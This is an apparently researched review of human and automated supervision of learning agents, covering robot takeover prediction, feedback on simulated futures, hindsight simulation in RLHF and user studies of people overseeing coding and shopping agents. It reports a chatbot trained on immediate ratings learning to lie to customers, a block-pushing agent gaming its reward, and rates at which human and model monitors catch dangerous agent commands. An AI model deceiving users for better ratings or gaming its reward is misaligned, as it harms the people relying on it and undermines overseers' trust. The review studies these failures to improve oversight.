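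For the same reason, they use p̂ only to adjust the choice of action and don't subtract it from the reward. An agent learns the long-term value of a state from the rewards that follow it, so a penalty in the reward would spread to earlier states. If the operator was nervous about the edge of the table, the agent would also undervalue harmless states on the way there. Keeping p̂ out of the reward confines the effect to actions that lead directly to a likely takeover. The operator's habits still influence the agent, which avoids whatever made the operator nervous.

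It also doesn't help when the operator should have taken over but didn't. If the operator's attention drifts as the robot improves, the software records the risky steps they missed as safe. If the operator wrongly treats a safe state as dangerous, that mistake can also last a long time, because once the robot avoids the state, it collects little new evidence that the state is safe.

Another approach estimates whether help would improve the result, rather than whether a person would offer it. *UniIntervene++* learns the value of letting the robot's policy act and compares it with the values of two automatic forms of assistance. In a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. Across five tasks, the system averaged 90% success with a person in control less than 1% of the time. Such a system is less likely to reflect one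 operator's nervousness, but it has to learn from results, and some failures are too damaging to allow during training.

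## Experiments with feedback on simulated futures

An agent can also make its most damaging mistakes inside a model of the world, where a person can judge them before they happen in reality. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to do such things to learn that they are bad, which researchers call the safe exploration problem. Simulated futures also remove the operator's time limit. Someone supervising the learning car has about two seconds to respond to the truck, but can take as long as they need to judge the same situation in a simulation.

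### How ReQueST works

The approach goes back to ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe it as follows:

1. The agent collects data on how its environment responds to actions. In the experiments it acted at random, but recordings of a careful person would also do. From these data, a network learns to predict what follows from each action.
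2. The software uses this model to make up sequences of behaviour that should be informative.
3. The user labels each step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A group of four networks, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
5. The agent starts work in the real environment, choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

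The software makes four types of query. The last column shows what each looked like in a car-racing game.

| The software looks for | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The highest predicted reward | To find bad behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
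| The most disagreement among the four networks | To settle unclear cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The least similarity to earlier queries | To cover more kinds of behaviour | The car stands still |

The first type of query shows roughly what the agent would do if it were deployed now, because the deployed agent will pursue the highest predicted reward. The other three types may show things it would never do. In one test, the reward model first learned from a few labelled demonstrations by the user. These led up and to the right towards a goal, and the model wrongly predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The highest-reward queries therefore ended up in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labelled these queries neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

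### Realistic and informative queries

A query can be very informative and still make no sense to the user. To balance the two, the software picks the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the sequence serves the purpose of the query, p(τ) is its probability according to the learned model, and λ is the weight given to realism. With λ at zero, the software might place the learning car upside down on top of the truck, which would be hard to label and not worth labelling. With a very high λ, it might only ever show ordinary driving on an empty road.

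The best value of λ depended on the task. In the racing game, ReQueST did best when every sequence had to be possible according to the model. For recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. In a navigation task, ReQueST succeeded only with λ = 0.

In the navigation task, a point had to move across a square to a goal without entering a trap. It started in the bottom left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the top right corner during the test, where it had to go round the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that requested labels only for behaviour the agent had carried out did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

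However, Reddy and colleagues designed this task to check that ReQueST works where they expected it to. The baselines rarely got near the trap in training, so they had almost no chance to learn about it. The researchers also wrote the model of the point's movement by hand. Each query was a single step that could jump anywhere on the map, so the user, a program that knew the true rewards, was in effect labelling places rather than judging behaviour. When testing started in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

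The racing game is better evidence, although the user was again a program. ReQueST beat both baselines even though it had to learn its model from images and the starting conditions stayed the same. Removing the lowest-reward queries reduced its performance most, which suggests that deliberately simulating accidents is useful.

### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

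Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, trying not to fall. A network trained on their 15,000 recordings learned to predict the next images. One contractor then watched short clips generated by the network and drew a reward curve for each, with high values near an apple and negative values near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and another 200 showed behaviour that the reward model rated highest or lowest. Each clip covered less than a second of play but took about a minute to judge, so a person could not give this feedback while supervising a moving agent.

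| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | At least 900 falls before it learned to avoid the edge |
| Random movement | 1 | Fell in about half of the episodes |

Contractors caused all the falls in ReQueST's training, during the exploration stage. When the researchers discarded every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the finished agent was about as safe as before. The model therefore didn't need examples of falls, because the contractors could mark the area near the edge as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such warning zone. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

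In another version, the distance between two blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from the contractor's curves.

The contractors spent 160 hours on the recordings and only ten on feedback, and performance stopped improving after about 250 curves. Once a model exists, an operator can train the agent with little feedback, but building the model takes a lot of human time per task unless many tasks can share it. Rahtz and colleagues would also have liked to watch the finished agent in simulation as a final check before deploying it, but the generated images did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough.

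### Correcting a policy inside a world model

*Hi-WM* (Human-in-the-World-Model; Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets people take control of simulated behaviour, whereas in ReQueST they only rate it. The policy acts inside a learned world model, and when a run goes wrong or looks likely to, the operator steps in with a short correction. The software saves states during the run, so the operator can go back to a point just before the failure and try a different correction. Each correction becomes a training example for the real policy.

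All of this feedback is proactive with respect to the real robot, even if the operator waits until the simulated robot has dropped something. Simulation could also supply the examples of recovery that are missing when operators take over early. The operator can let the learning car get within nine metres of the truck, save that state, and record both a hard stop and a sharp swerve from it.

Rewinding is harder on a physical robot, because someone may have to put the arm and the objects back where they were. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a version for real robots, which pairs the part of a run the operator rejected with a correction from the same starting point. *Rollback* (2026) rewinds a world model as Hi-WM does, but uses a search program instead of a person to explore the alternatives.

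Li and colleagues tested Hi-WM with two kinds of policy on three real-world tasks involving rigid and soft objects. Success rates rose by an average of 37.9 percentage points over the original policy and by 19.0 points over a baseline that also ran the policy in the world model. The second figure is probably the better estimate of what human correction adds, since both methods used the world model.

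The success rates of policies in the world model correlated closely with those on the real robot (r = 0.953). This suggests that the model can be used to judge which of two policies is better, but it doesn't show that the model reveals most failures. If three policies succeeded 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on the real robot and 70%, 80% and 90% in the model, the correlation would be perfect, but an operator watching the simulation would see fewer than half as many failures as occur in reality.

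*HIER* (2026) also begins with simulation, but people correct the policy only once it is running on a real robot. A policy and a world model first learn from a few demonstrations. The policy then practises in the world model, and a second copy of it learns from these runs. That copy controls the real robot while a person occasionally intervenes, and the best of the corrected runs help train the final policy. On several tasks with a real robot arm, the final policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time, an improvement of more than 50% over ordinary training on demonstrations.

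The results of Hi-WM and HIER aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and starting policies. HIER's result also isn't evidence for feedback on simulated futures, because the person corrects only real behaviour. (The same is true of WHIRL, which uses its world model to predict takeovers.) Unlike Hi-WM, HIER therefore doesn't keep the robot out of danger during training, but the operator has a chance to notice the world model's errors on the real robot.

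### World models that predict success

An operator can correct a failure only if the simulation shows it, and world models learn mostly from recordings of success. The model in *Ctrl-World* (2025), for example, can generate consistent video for more than 20 seconds, but it was trained on 95,000 recordings from DROID, where Hu and colleagues found recoveries to be rare. *VLAW* (2026) warns that the training data for such models contain too few failures.

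Suppose that in every recording, a robot reaches for a cup, grips it firmly and lifts it. A model can predict all these recordings by learning that robots that reach for cups end up holding them, without learning that this depends on the grip. It may then also show a successful lift when the robot barely closes its fingers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *World Models Dream of Success*. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores actions can fit the data as well as one that doesn't. A trained network may still learn how actions affect outcomes, so they also measured what happens in practice.

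The researchers took successful demonstrations in a simulator, changed the robot's actions partway through (for example, by loosening its grip), and ran the changed actions to see what would happen. This gave them 484 failures on ten tabletop tasks. They then tested Cosmos Policy, a model that scores how well each plan will turn out. Even after further training on its original data, the model scored 80% of the failures above 0.5, which the researchers treated as the line between success and failure.

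As well as being optimistic about some runs, the model scored 31% of the successful runs as failures. Its warnings were therefore more common for runs that would succeed than for runs that would fail. Cai and colleagues' tests with random noise would not reveal such a consistent error.

### Repairing the predictions

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CureWM, trains the model further on the changed runs, both failed and successful. The share of failures that the model scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four repetitions, averaging 38%. In the repetition that reached 30%, the false alarm rate on successful runs rose from 31% to 38%.

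Suppose a robot makes 100 runs, of which 20 would fail. At the rates of this best repetition, the warnings would be as follows:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings for the 20 failing runs | 4 | 14 |
| Warnings for the 80 successful runs | 25 | 30 |

The repaired model is clearly more useful, but an operator who acted on every warning would still intervene unnecessarily about twice for each failure caught. A low rate of false success predictions can also be misleading. On a set of longer tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing runs, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones.

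The researchers repeated the test with a version of Ctrl-World and a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They gave the model 30 action sequences that had failed on the real arm. After further training on successful runs only, the model predicted images that were closer to a successful ending than to the real one in 27 of the 30 cases. After the repair, it did so in ten.

This measure compares images automatically and might miss failures that a person would notice, so three raters watched predictions for 15 of the failures without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged eight of the unrepaired model's predictions to be successes, and none of the repaired model's. The test is small, but it is the most relevant one for proactive feedback because it suggests that an operator relying on the unrepaired model's predictions would have approved about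 half of the failing plans.

For this repair, the researchers had to make the real arm fail 90 times to teach the model what failure looks like. That is acceptable with a cup, but in dangerous tasks, avoiding such failures is the main reason to use simulated futures. The repair also worked poorly when transferred from cups to cubes, so each new task may need its own set of failures.

Ordinary failures from a policy's own attempts may be less useful for this purpose than failures made by changing a demonstration. Training on 140 changed demonstrations increased the average gap between the scores of successful and failed runs to 0.124, while training on 140 of the policy's own failures increased it to only 0.014. *VLAW* nevertheless uses a policy's own real runs to improve its world model. It reports that the policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points and attributes 11.6 points to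 training on simulated runs.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better control either. One version of the repair made the robot worse at some simulated kitchen tasks. Its successes fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts at opening a drawer, and from 30 to 23 out of 30 at closing a double door. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict and to act, which may explain why retraining its predictions damaged its control.

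### Rescued and broken runs

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang et al., 2026) measures what happens when a machine acts on such forecasts. Its system leaves a robot's policy unchanged and adds a monitor and a planner. The monitor estimates how close the policy is to completing its task. If the policy no longer seems to be making progress, the planner generates many variations of the actions the policy would carry out next and simulates each variation in a world model. It then executes the first few actions of the best one and returns control to the policy.

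The researchers ran each of ten simulated tabletop tasks 300 times with the system and 300 times without it, using the same starting positions and random numbers. Matching runs were therefore identical until the monitor fired, so any difference in outcome was due to the intervention. Studies of human takeovers can rarely make this comparison because researchers usually can't know what the agent would have done if left alone.

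The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The monitor fired on 94% of the runs that would have failed and 16% of those that would have succeeded, which gives roughly these totals:

| | Runs that would have failed | Runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 822 | 2,178 |
| Monitor fired | 773 | 348 |
| Intervention changed the outcome | 369 rescued | 102 broken |

When the monitor fired, the planner rescued about 48% of the failing runs and ruined about 29% of the good ones. The simplest threshold rule assumes that an intervention always works and costs a fixed amount of effort. Here, if p is the probability of failure, intervening is worthwhile only if

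0.48 × p > 0.29 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 38%. This assumes that the two rates are the same for every intervention, but they varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Success without the system | Success with it | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 67% | 94% | 86 | 5 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 53% | 74% | 88 | 26 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 80% | 79% | 9 | 12 |
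| Turn on the stove | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0 |

In the first task, the policy often moved towards the wrong drawer, and a small push towards the right one was enough to correct it. In the third task, the world model predicted successful grasps of the thin bottle that failed in the simulator, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Searching for the best predicted result makes this problem worse, because the search may select the plan whose result the model overestimates most. A human operator who looks at the actual bottle while correcting the robot is less likely to be misled by these prediction errors.

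The corrective action mattered as much as the warning. Another system intervened on the same schedule, but its fallback policy was designed to keep the robot in states from which it could still succeed. On the rack task, it rescued seven runs but caused 80 to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

A test on a real robot arm supports the same conclusion. The arm had to open a cloth-lidded lunchbox, and it succeeded in 40% of 120 runs without the system and 60% of 50 runs with it. In 16 of those 50 runs the monitor never fired, and all 16 succeeded. It fired in the other 34, and 20 of those still failed, so the system detected a problem in every failed run but could not always correct it.

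### Foresight and hindsight in ratings

Forecasts can also distort feedback when there is no display or robot, because the person giving feedback has to guess what will happen next. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. People usually give these ratings before acting on the advice, so they have to predict how useful it will be, often based mainly on what the chatbot tells them.

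In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a chatbot for making people expect good results, whether or not the results follow. They define an answer's foresight value as the benefit the rater expects, given their beliefs after the conversation, and its hindsight value as the benefit a simulator predicts without having read the conversation.

Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and a purchase that doesn't meet the customer's requirement as −1. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it, buying nothing therefore scores best. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

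| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "The cheapest one has 8K" (false) | Buys it | +1 | −1 |

If customers rate the chatbot before the television arrives, training rewards the chatbot for the lie. The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), lets the customer decide, simulates the outcome, and only then collects the rating.

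For training, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the simulator. Two smaller models learned to be shopping assistants from 10,000 comparisons. When trained on immediate ratings, one of them received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. When trained with simulated hindsight, the same model received an average rating of 0.41, and the average benefit rose to +0.18.

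Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of the other assistant. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and could return it. Finally, all participants gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
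| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so people apparently couldn't tell that one assistant was misleading them. The differences in the other three rows are large and statistically significant. The task was simple, since participants could ask only about the price and the feature they needed, and the assistants were small models that are now old. The study is still good evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, and that showing raters the consequences reduces the problem.

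### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can tolerate an inaccurate simulator. The simulator doesn't receive the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't learn to influence its predictions through word choice. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. The average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

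This argument covers only part of the problem. A chatbot can't talk the simulator into a mistake, but it can still profit from a mistake that the simulator makes regularly. Suppose the simulator notices a missing feature with probability q and otherwise reports that the customer is happy. The false claim about the television then has an average simulated value of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

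The honest answer is worth 0, so training favours the lie whenever q is below 50%. If the simulator missed failures as often as Cosmos Policy did, q would be about 20% and the lie would be worth +0.6. The weaker simulator in the experiment was evidently better than this, but it is easy to predict whether a television has a certain feature. The effects of medical or financial advice would be much harder to predict.

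The length of the simulation matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 point and counts 10% less than the one before, the omitted steps can change a comparison by up to 9 points with no steps of hindsight and by about 1.1 points with twenty. The proof assumes that the simulated steps are correct, but prediction errors usually accumulate over a long simulation. The best length therefore depends on the simulator's quality, much as the best preview horizon depends on the forecast's quality. The study with 200 people couldn't test either problem because its participants saw accurate outcomes.

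## User and field studies of people supervising language-model agents

### Discrete actions and written plans

A language-model agent acts by running commands, editing files, filling in web pages or sending messages. For example, an online shop might ask an agent to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The agent reads the refund policy, looks up the customer's orders, issues the refunds and sends an email. The software can pause before any of these steps until a person approves it. A shop manager can think about a refund for an hour, whereas the learning car's operator has only seconds.

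Lead time therefore matters less with such agents, and attention matters more. A run can involve hundreds of steps, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude models to classify almost a million actions by agents built on those models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an operator who checks every step checks about 125 steps for each irreversible one.

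The forecast also differs in that it is usually a written plan, such as "read the policy, find the late orders, refund 10% of each, email the customer". A manager can see within seconds whether a step is missing. But the plan lists only what the agent intends to do, and a mistake may not appear until the agent does it. If the shop has two versions of its policy and the agent opens the outdated one, every refund will be wrong even though the plan was correct.

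### How developers supervise coding agents

Programmers were among the first people to supervise language-model agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms of oversight the study describes partly reflect its questions.

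Control in advance meant writing instructions and limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file explaining the project to the agent, while a third used the default settings. People's choices depended on the failures they had seen or could imagine.

Joint planning meant agreeing on a design before the agent wrote any code. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project. Developers also split jobs into small pieces they could test separately. When a description didn't convey the idea, one developer wrote the few crucial lines of code and left the rest to the agent.

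Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They noticed problems from rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting the agent at that point was unreliable. One developer's agent kept going wrong after being redirected, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If that is typical, correcting an agent before the run takes much less work than making the same correction halfway through.

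Developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, and another let agents run freely on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as skimming the code or treating passing tests as proof that it was correct. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Checking the agent's plan instead of its work was the riskiest shortcut, because the agent may not follow the plan. The interviews record only what developers said they did, so they can't show how often this happens or how many mistakes any of these habits catch.

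### Editing a plan before the agent carries it out

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing with 248 participants. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo drafted plans for six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting alarms, and carried them out in a simulation. In some conditions, participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Splitting was useful because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it could miss a transaction if a step contained two. In some conditions, participants also supervised the execution and could approve, comment on or replace each action.

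Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. But it also made some good plans worse, increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence in their decisions. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan or result that was right, or distrusted one that was wrong. Neither editing the plan nor supervising the execution improved calibration, possibly because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

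The design makes it hard to tell why people helped in some tasks and did harm in others. All three tasks with flawed plans were ones people considered risky, such as moving money, and all three with correct plans were low-risk. People may have edited more carefully when more was at stake.

Whether editing helps overall depends on how good the plans are to begin with. Suppose that people repair 40% of flawed plans and spoil 10% of correct ones:

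| Share of plans that are correct at first | Repaired, per 100 plans | Spoiled, per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model, and current agents presumably write better plans, so routine editing probably helps less now than it did in this experiment, although people may also spoil fewer plans when editing. Editing should still be worthwhile when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which of two acceptable designs their company prefers.

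### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's coding agent asked by default for approval before running commands or changing files, and that over time users stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

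The difference in approval rates between plans and commands is large enough to suggest that people give more thought to one plan than to a hundred separate commands. Carelessness may not explain all of the difference, since most commands are safe to approve and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because they have found a mistake.

An experiment described in the same announcement gives better evidence of inattention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

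The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything it let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few requests, but this experiment gives little reason to add routine human approval on top of a good classifier.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval requests with the classifier for most users. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people whose own files were at risk would probably look more carefully. These two caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and Mackworth found a similar decline in people watching a pointer.

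In Anthropic's earlier analysis of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike delegating stop using the product early.

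As people gain experience, they seem to rely less on proactive feedback (refusing a command) and more on reactive feedback (interrupting the agent). This is reasonable if most mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in code, but not if the agent's next step is to delete a customer database.

The agent can also start the exchange. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), which lets the user choose without having to notice beforehand that a decision is coming.

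### Checking finished code for hidden mistakes

Reviewing code after an agent has written it is reactive, but it still requires foresight, because code that runs perfectly on the examples at hand may fail on other inputs, which the reviewer has to imagine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that the supplied checks revealed, and in two it had a mistake that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

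Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes for which there was a usable result. Nearly all of them did some extra checking, but much of it could not have revealed the problem:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
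| Fixed it | 26 |

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced this kind of evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

People were usually unaware that they had missed a silent mistake, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix one. More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent mistakes (57%, compared with 17% for beginners), but people who used agents more often did not.

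Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze, heart rate and breathing to look for signs of careful checking, but none of these measures reliably distinguished the mistakes people fixed from those they missed. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it, though part of this difference is the time it takes to fix a mistake. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it.

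A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes when the task came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This finding is tentative because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Seeing their results after the first three tasks may have had a more lasting effect on participants. They fixed 28% of silent mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, although practice could also explain the improvement.

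Developers might do better or worse at work than in the study. They might do better because they have more reason to care about the result; one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. But they might do worse with a more reliable agent, because the study's agent wrote wrong code in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious.

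### Simulating the options before a decision

People might foresee more if the agent showed them what each choice would lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that an agent simulate several possible futures before each important decision and show them to the user. The paper notes that agents often consider many options internally but show the user only the one they recommend.

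Their example is a trip through several cities. The agent suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and a user who sees only that suggestion may well approve it. With simulation, the user also sees that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids this risk for another $50, and that flying to a different airport opens up other options. The later flight is worth the extra $50 if a delay would cost the user more than $50/0.3, or about $167.

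He and Lim describe three design choices:

- Depth is how far ahead the simulation looks. A short simulation may stop before the missed connection, and a long one becomes less certain and gives the user more to read.
- Breadth is how many futures the user sees. One future hides the alternatives, and too many are overwhelming, especially if they are nearly the same.
- Detail is how precisely the software works out each future. Actually running a piece of code in a safe copy of the system is informative but slow. A language model's rough description is quick but may leave out something important.

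The number of possible futures grows quickly as the software looks further ahead and considers more options. With three options at each decision, there are 3 possible futures after one decision and 81 after four, so the software has to choose which to show. A bad choice could mislead the user as much as a bad forecast. He and Lim suggest showing futures that reveal a real trade-off or a hidden risk.

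He and Lim's paper is a perspective paper, with no experiment or working system. The proposal looks most practical for code, where a safe copy can show exactly which files a command would delete. For travel, airline records could supply a reasonable estimate in place of the 30%, but a language model asked to imagine the trip may be too optimistic, as He and Lim acknowledge and as happened in the tests of robot world models. A precise but wrong percentage could be worse than none, because the user would have less reason to look for the risk themselves.

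### Stepping in before an irreversible action

A supervisor can also save effort by checking only the steps that can't be undone. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with language models as supervisors. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, on tasks with traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. A supervisor saw the whole run so far and the agent's next action before every refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished. It could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

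Because the shop is simulated, the researchers could measure the effect of each intervention. They restored the shop to its state just before the intervention, carried out the supervisor's action and let the agent continue the task from there, repeating this five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with the supervisor's action and one of the five with its own, the intervention raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. Crosby and colleagues used a similar method to measure rescued and broken runs in their robot simulator.

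The test used 62 runs that would fail and 25 that would succeed, and the supervisors didn't know which were which.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Average gain on failing runs | Successful runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
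| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost all of the 62 failing runs, but the gains were equivalent to rescuing only 19 to 28 of them. Deciding that something was wrong was apparently easier than finding a single action to fix it. Unnecessary interventions changed the success rate on good runs by less than one point, because most were refunds or emails that the agent could work around. Such interventions did far more damage in Crosby and colleagues' experiment, probably because taking over a robot's arm mid-grasp is more disruptive than sending an email in the agent's place.

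Canale and Soulis's results for GPT-6.1 Sol show that intervening early is not always best. When they told the model that a run had failed and let it choose any step to correct, its corrections added 45.2 points, about as many as the best live supervisor's, but it came last as a live supervisor. It tended to intervene earlier than the others, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. The agent still had to make the crucial decision itself and could repeat its mistake. An operator takes a similar risk by telling the shop's agent to reread the policy instead of waiting for the refund and correcting the amount.

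The supervisors' task was also easier than real supervision in two ways. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that almost always failed or almost always succeeded when repeated, which removed the cases with uncertain outcomes. Also, 71% of the runs were going to fail, so a supervisor could raise a false alarm in only 29% of them. If only 50 runs in 1,000 were going to fail, a supervisor that intervened in 12% of good runs, as two in this study did, would raise 114 false alarms.

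The results show that the record of a run often contains enough information to prevent a failure just before an irreversible step. No people acted as supervisors, so the experiment didn't measure how well a person would do. A person could in principle use the same information, but a run had 17 such steps on average, and the models reread the whole record at each one. Few people would do that for long, judging by how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped reading. It might be more realistic for a model to check every irreversible step and pass the doubtful ones to a person, although this experiment didn't test that.

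### Corrections that outlast a single run

Most of this feedback affects one run without changing the agent. If the shop manager corrects a refund today, the agent may make the same mistake tomorrow. The simplest remedy is to write the correction down, as the developers with instruction files did. The agent then reads it at the start of every run, but its policy stays the same.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a system that displays a coding agent's run as a diagram. A user can go back to any earlier step, give a correction and let the agent continue from there. A language model then turns the correction into a short written "skill" for later tasks. For example, if the user tells the agent to inspect existing code before editing it, the skill might be a general instruction to do so.

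Yan and colleagues tested the skills on 20 new programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts without the skills and 68 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The 15.5% reduction in running costs may be a more useful result. The feedback came from a program rather than from people. The program checked whether the agent had solved each practice task and supplied one of a few fixed comments, such as a reminder to find the cause of the problem more carefully. Real users could give much more specific corrections.

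*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses corrections to change what happens inside the model. It studies agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might write "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. The interventions came from a program rather than from people. The program had the right answer and intervened whenever the agent asked needlessly. People who judged a sample of cases without seeing the program's verdicts closely agreed with them.

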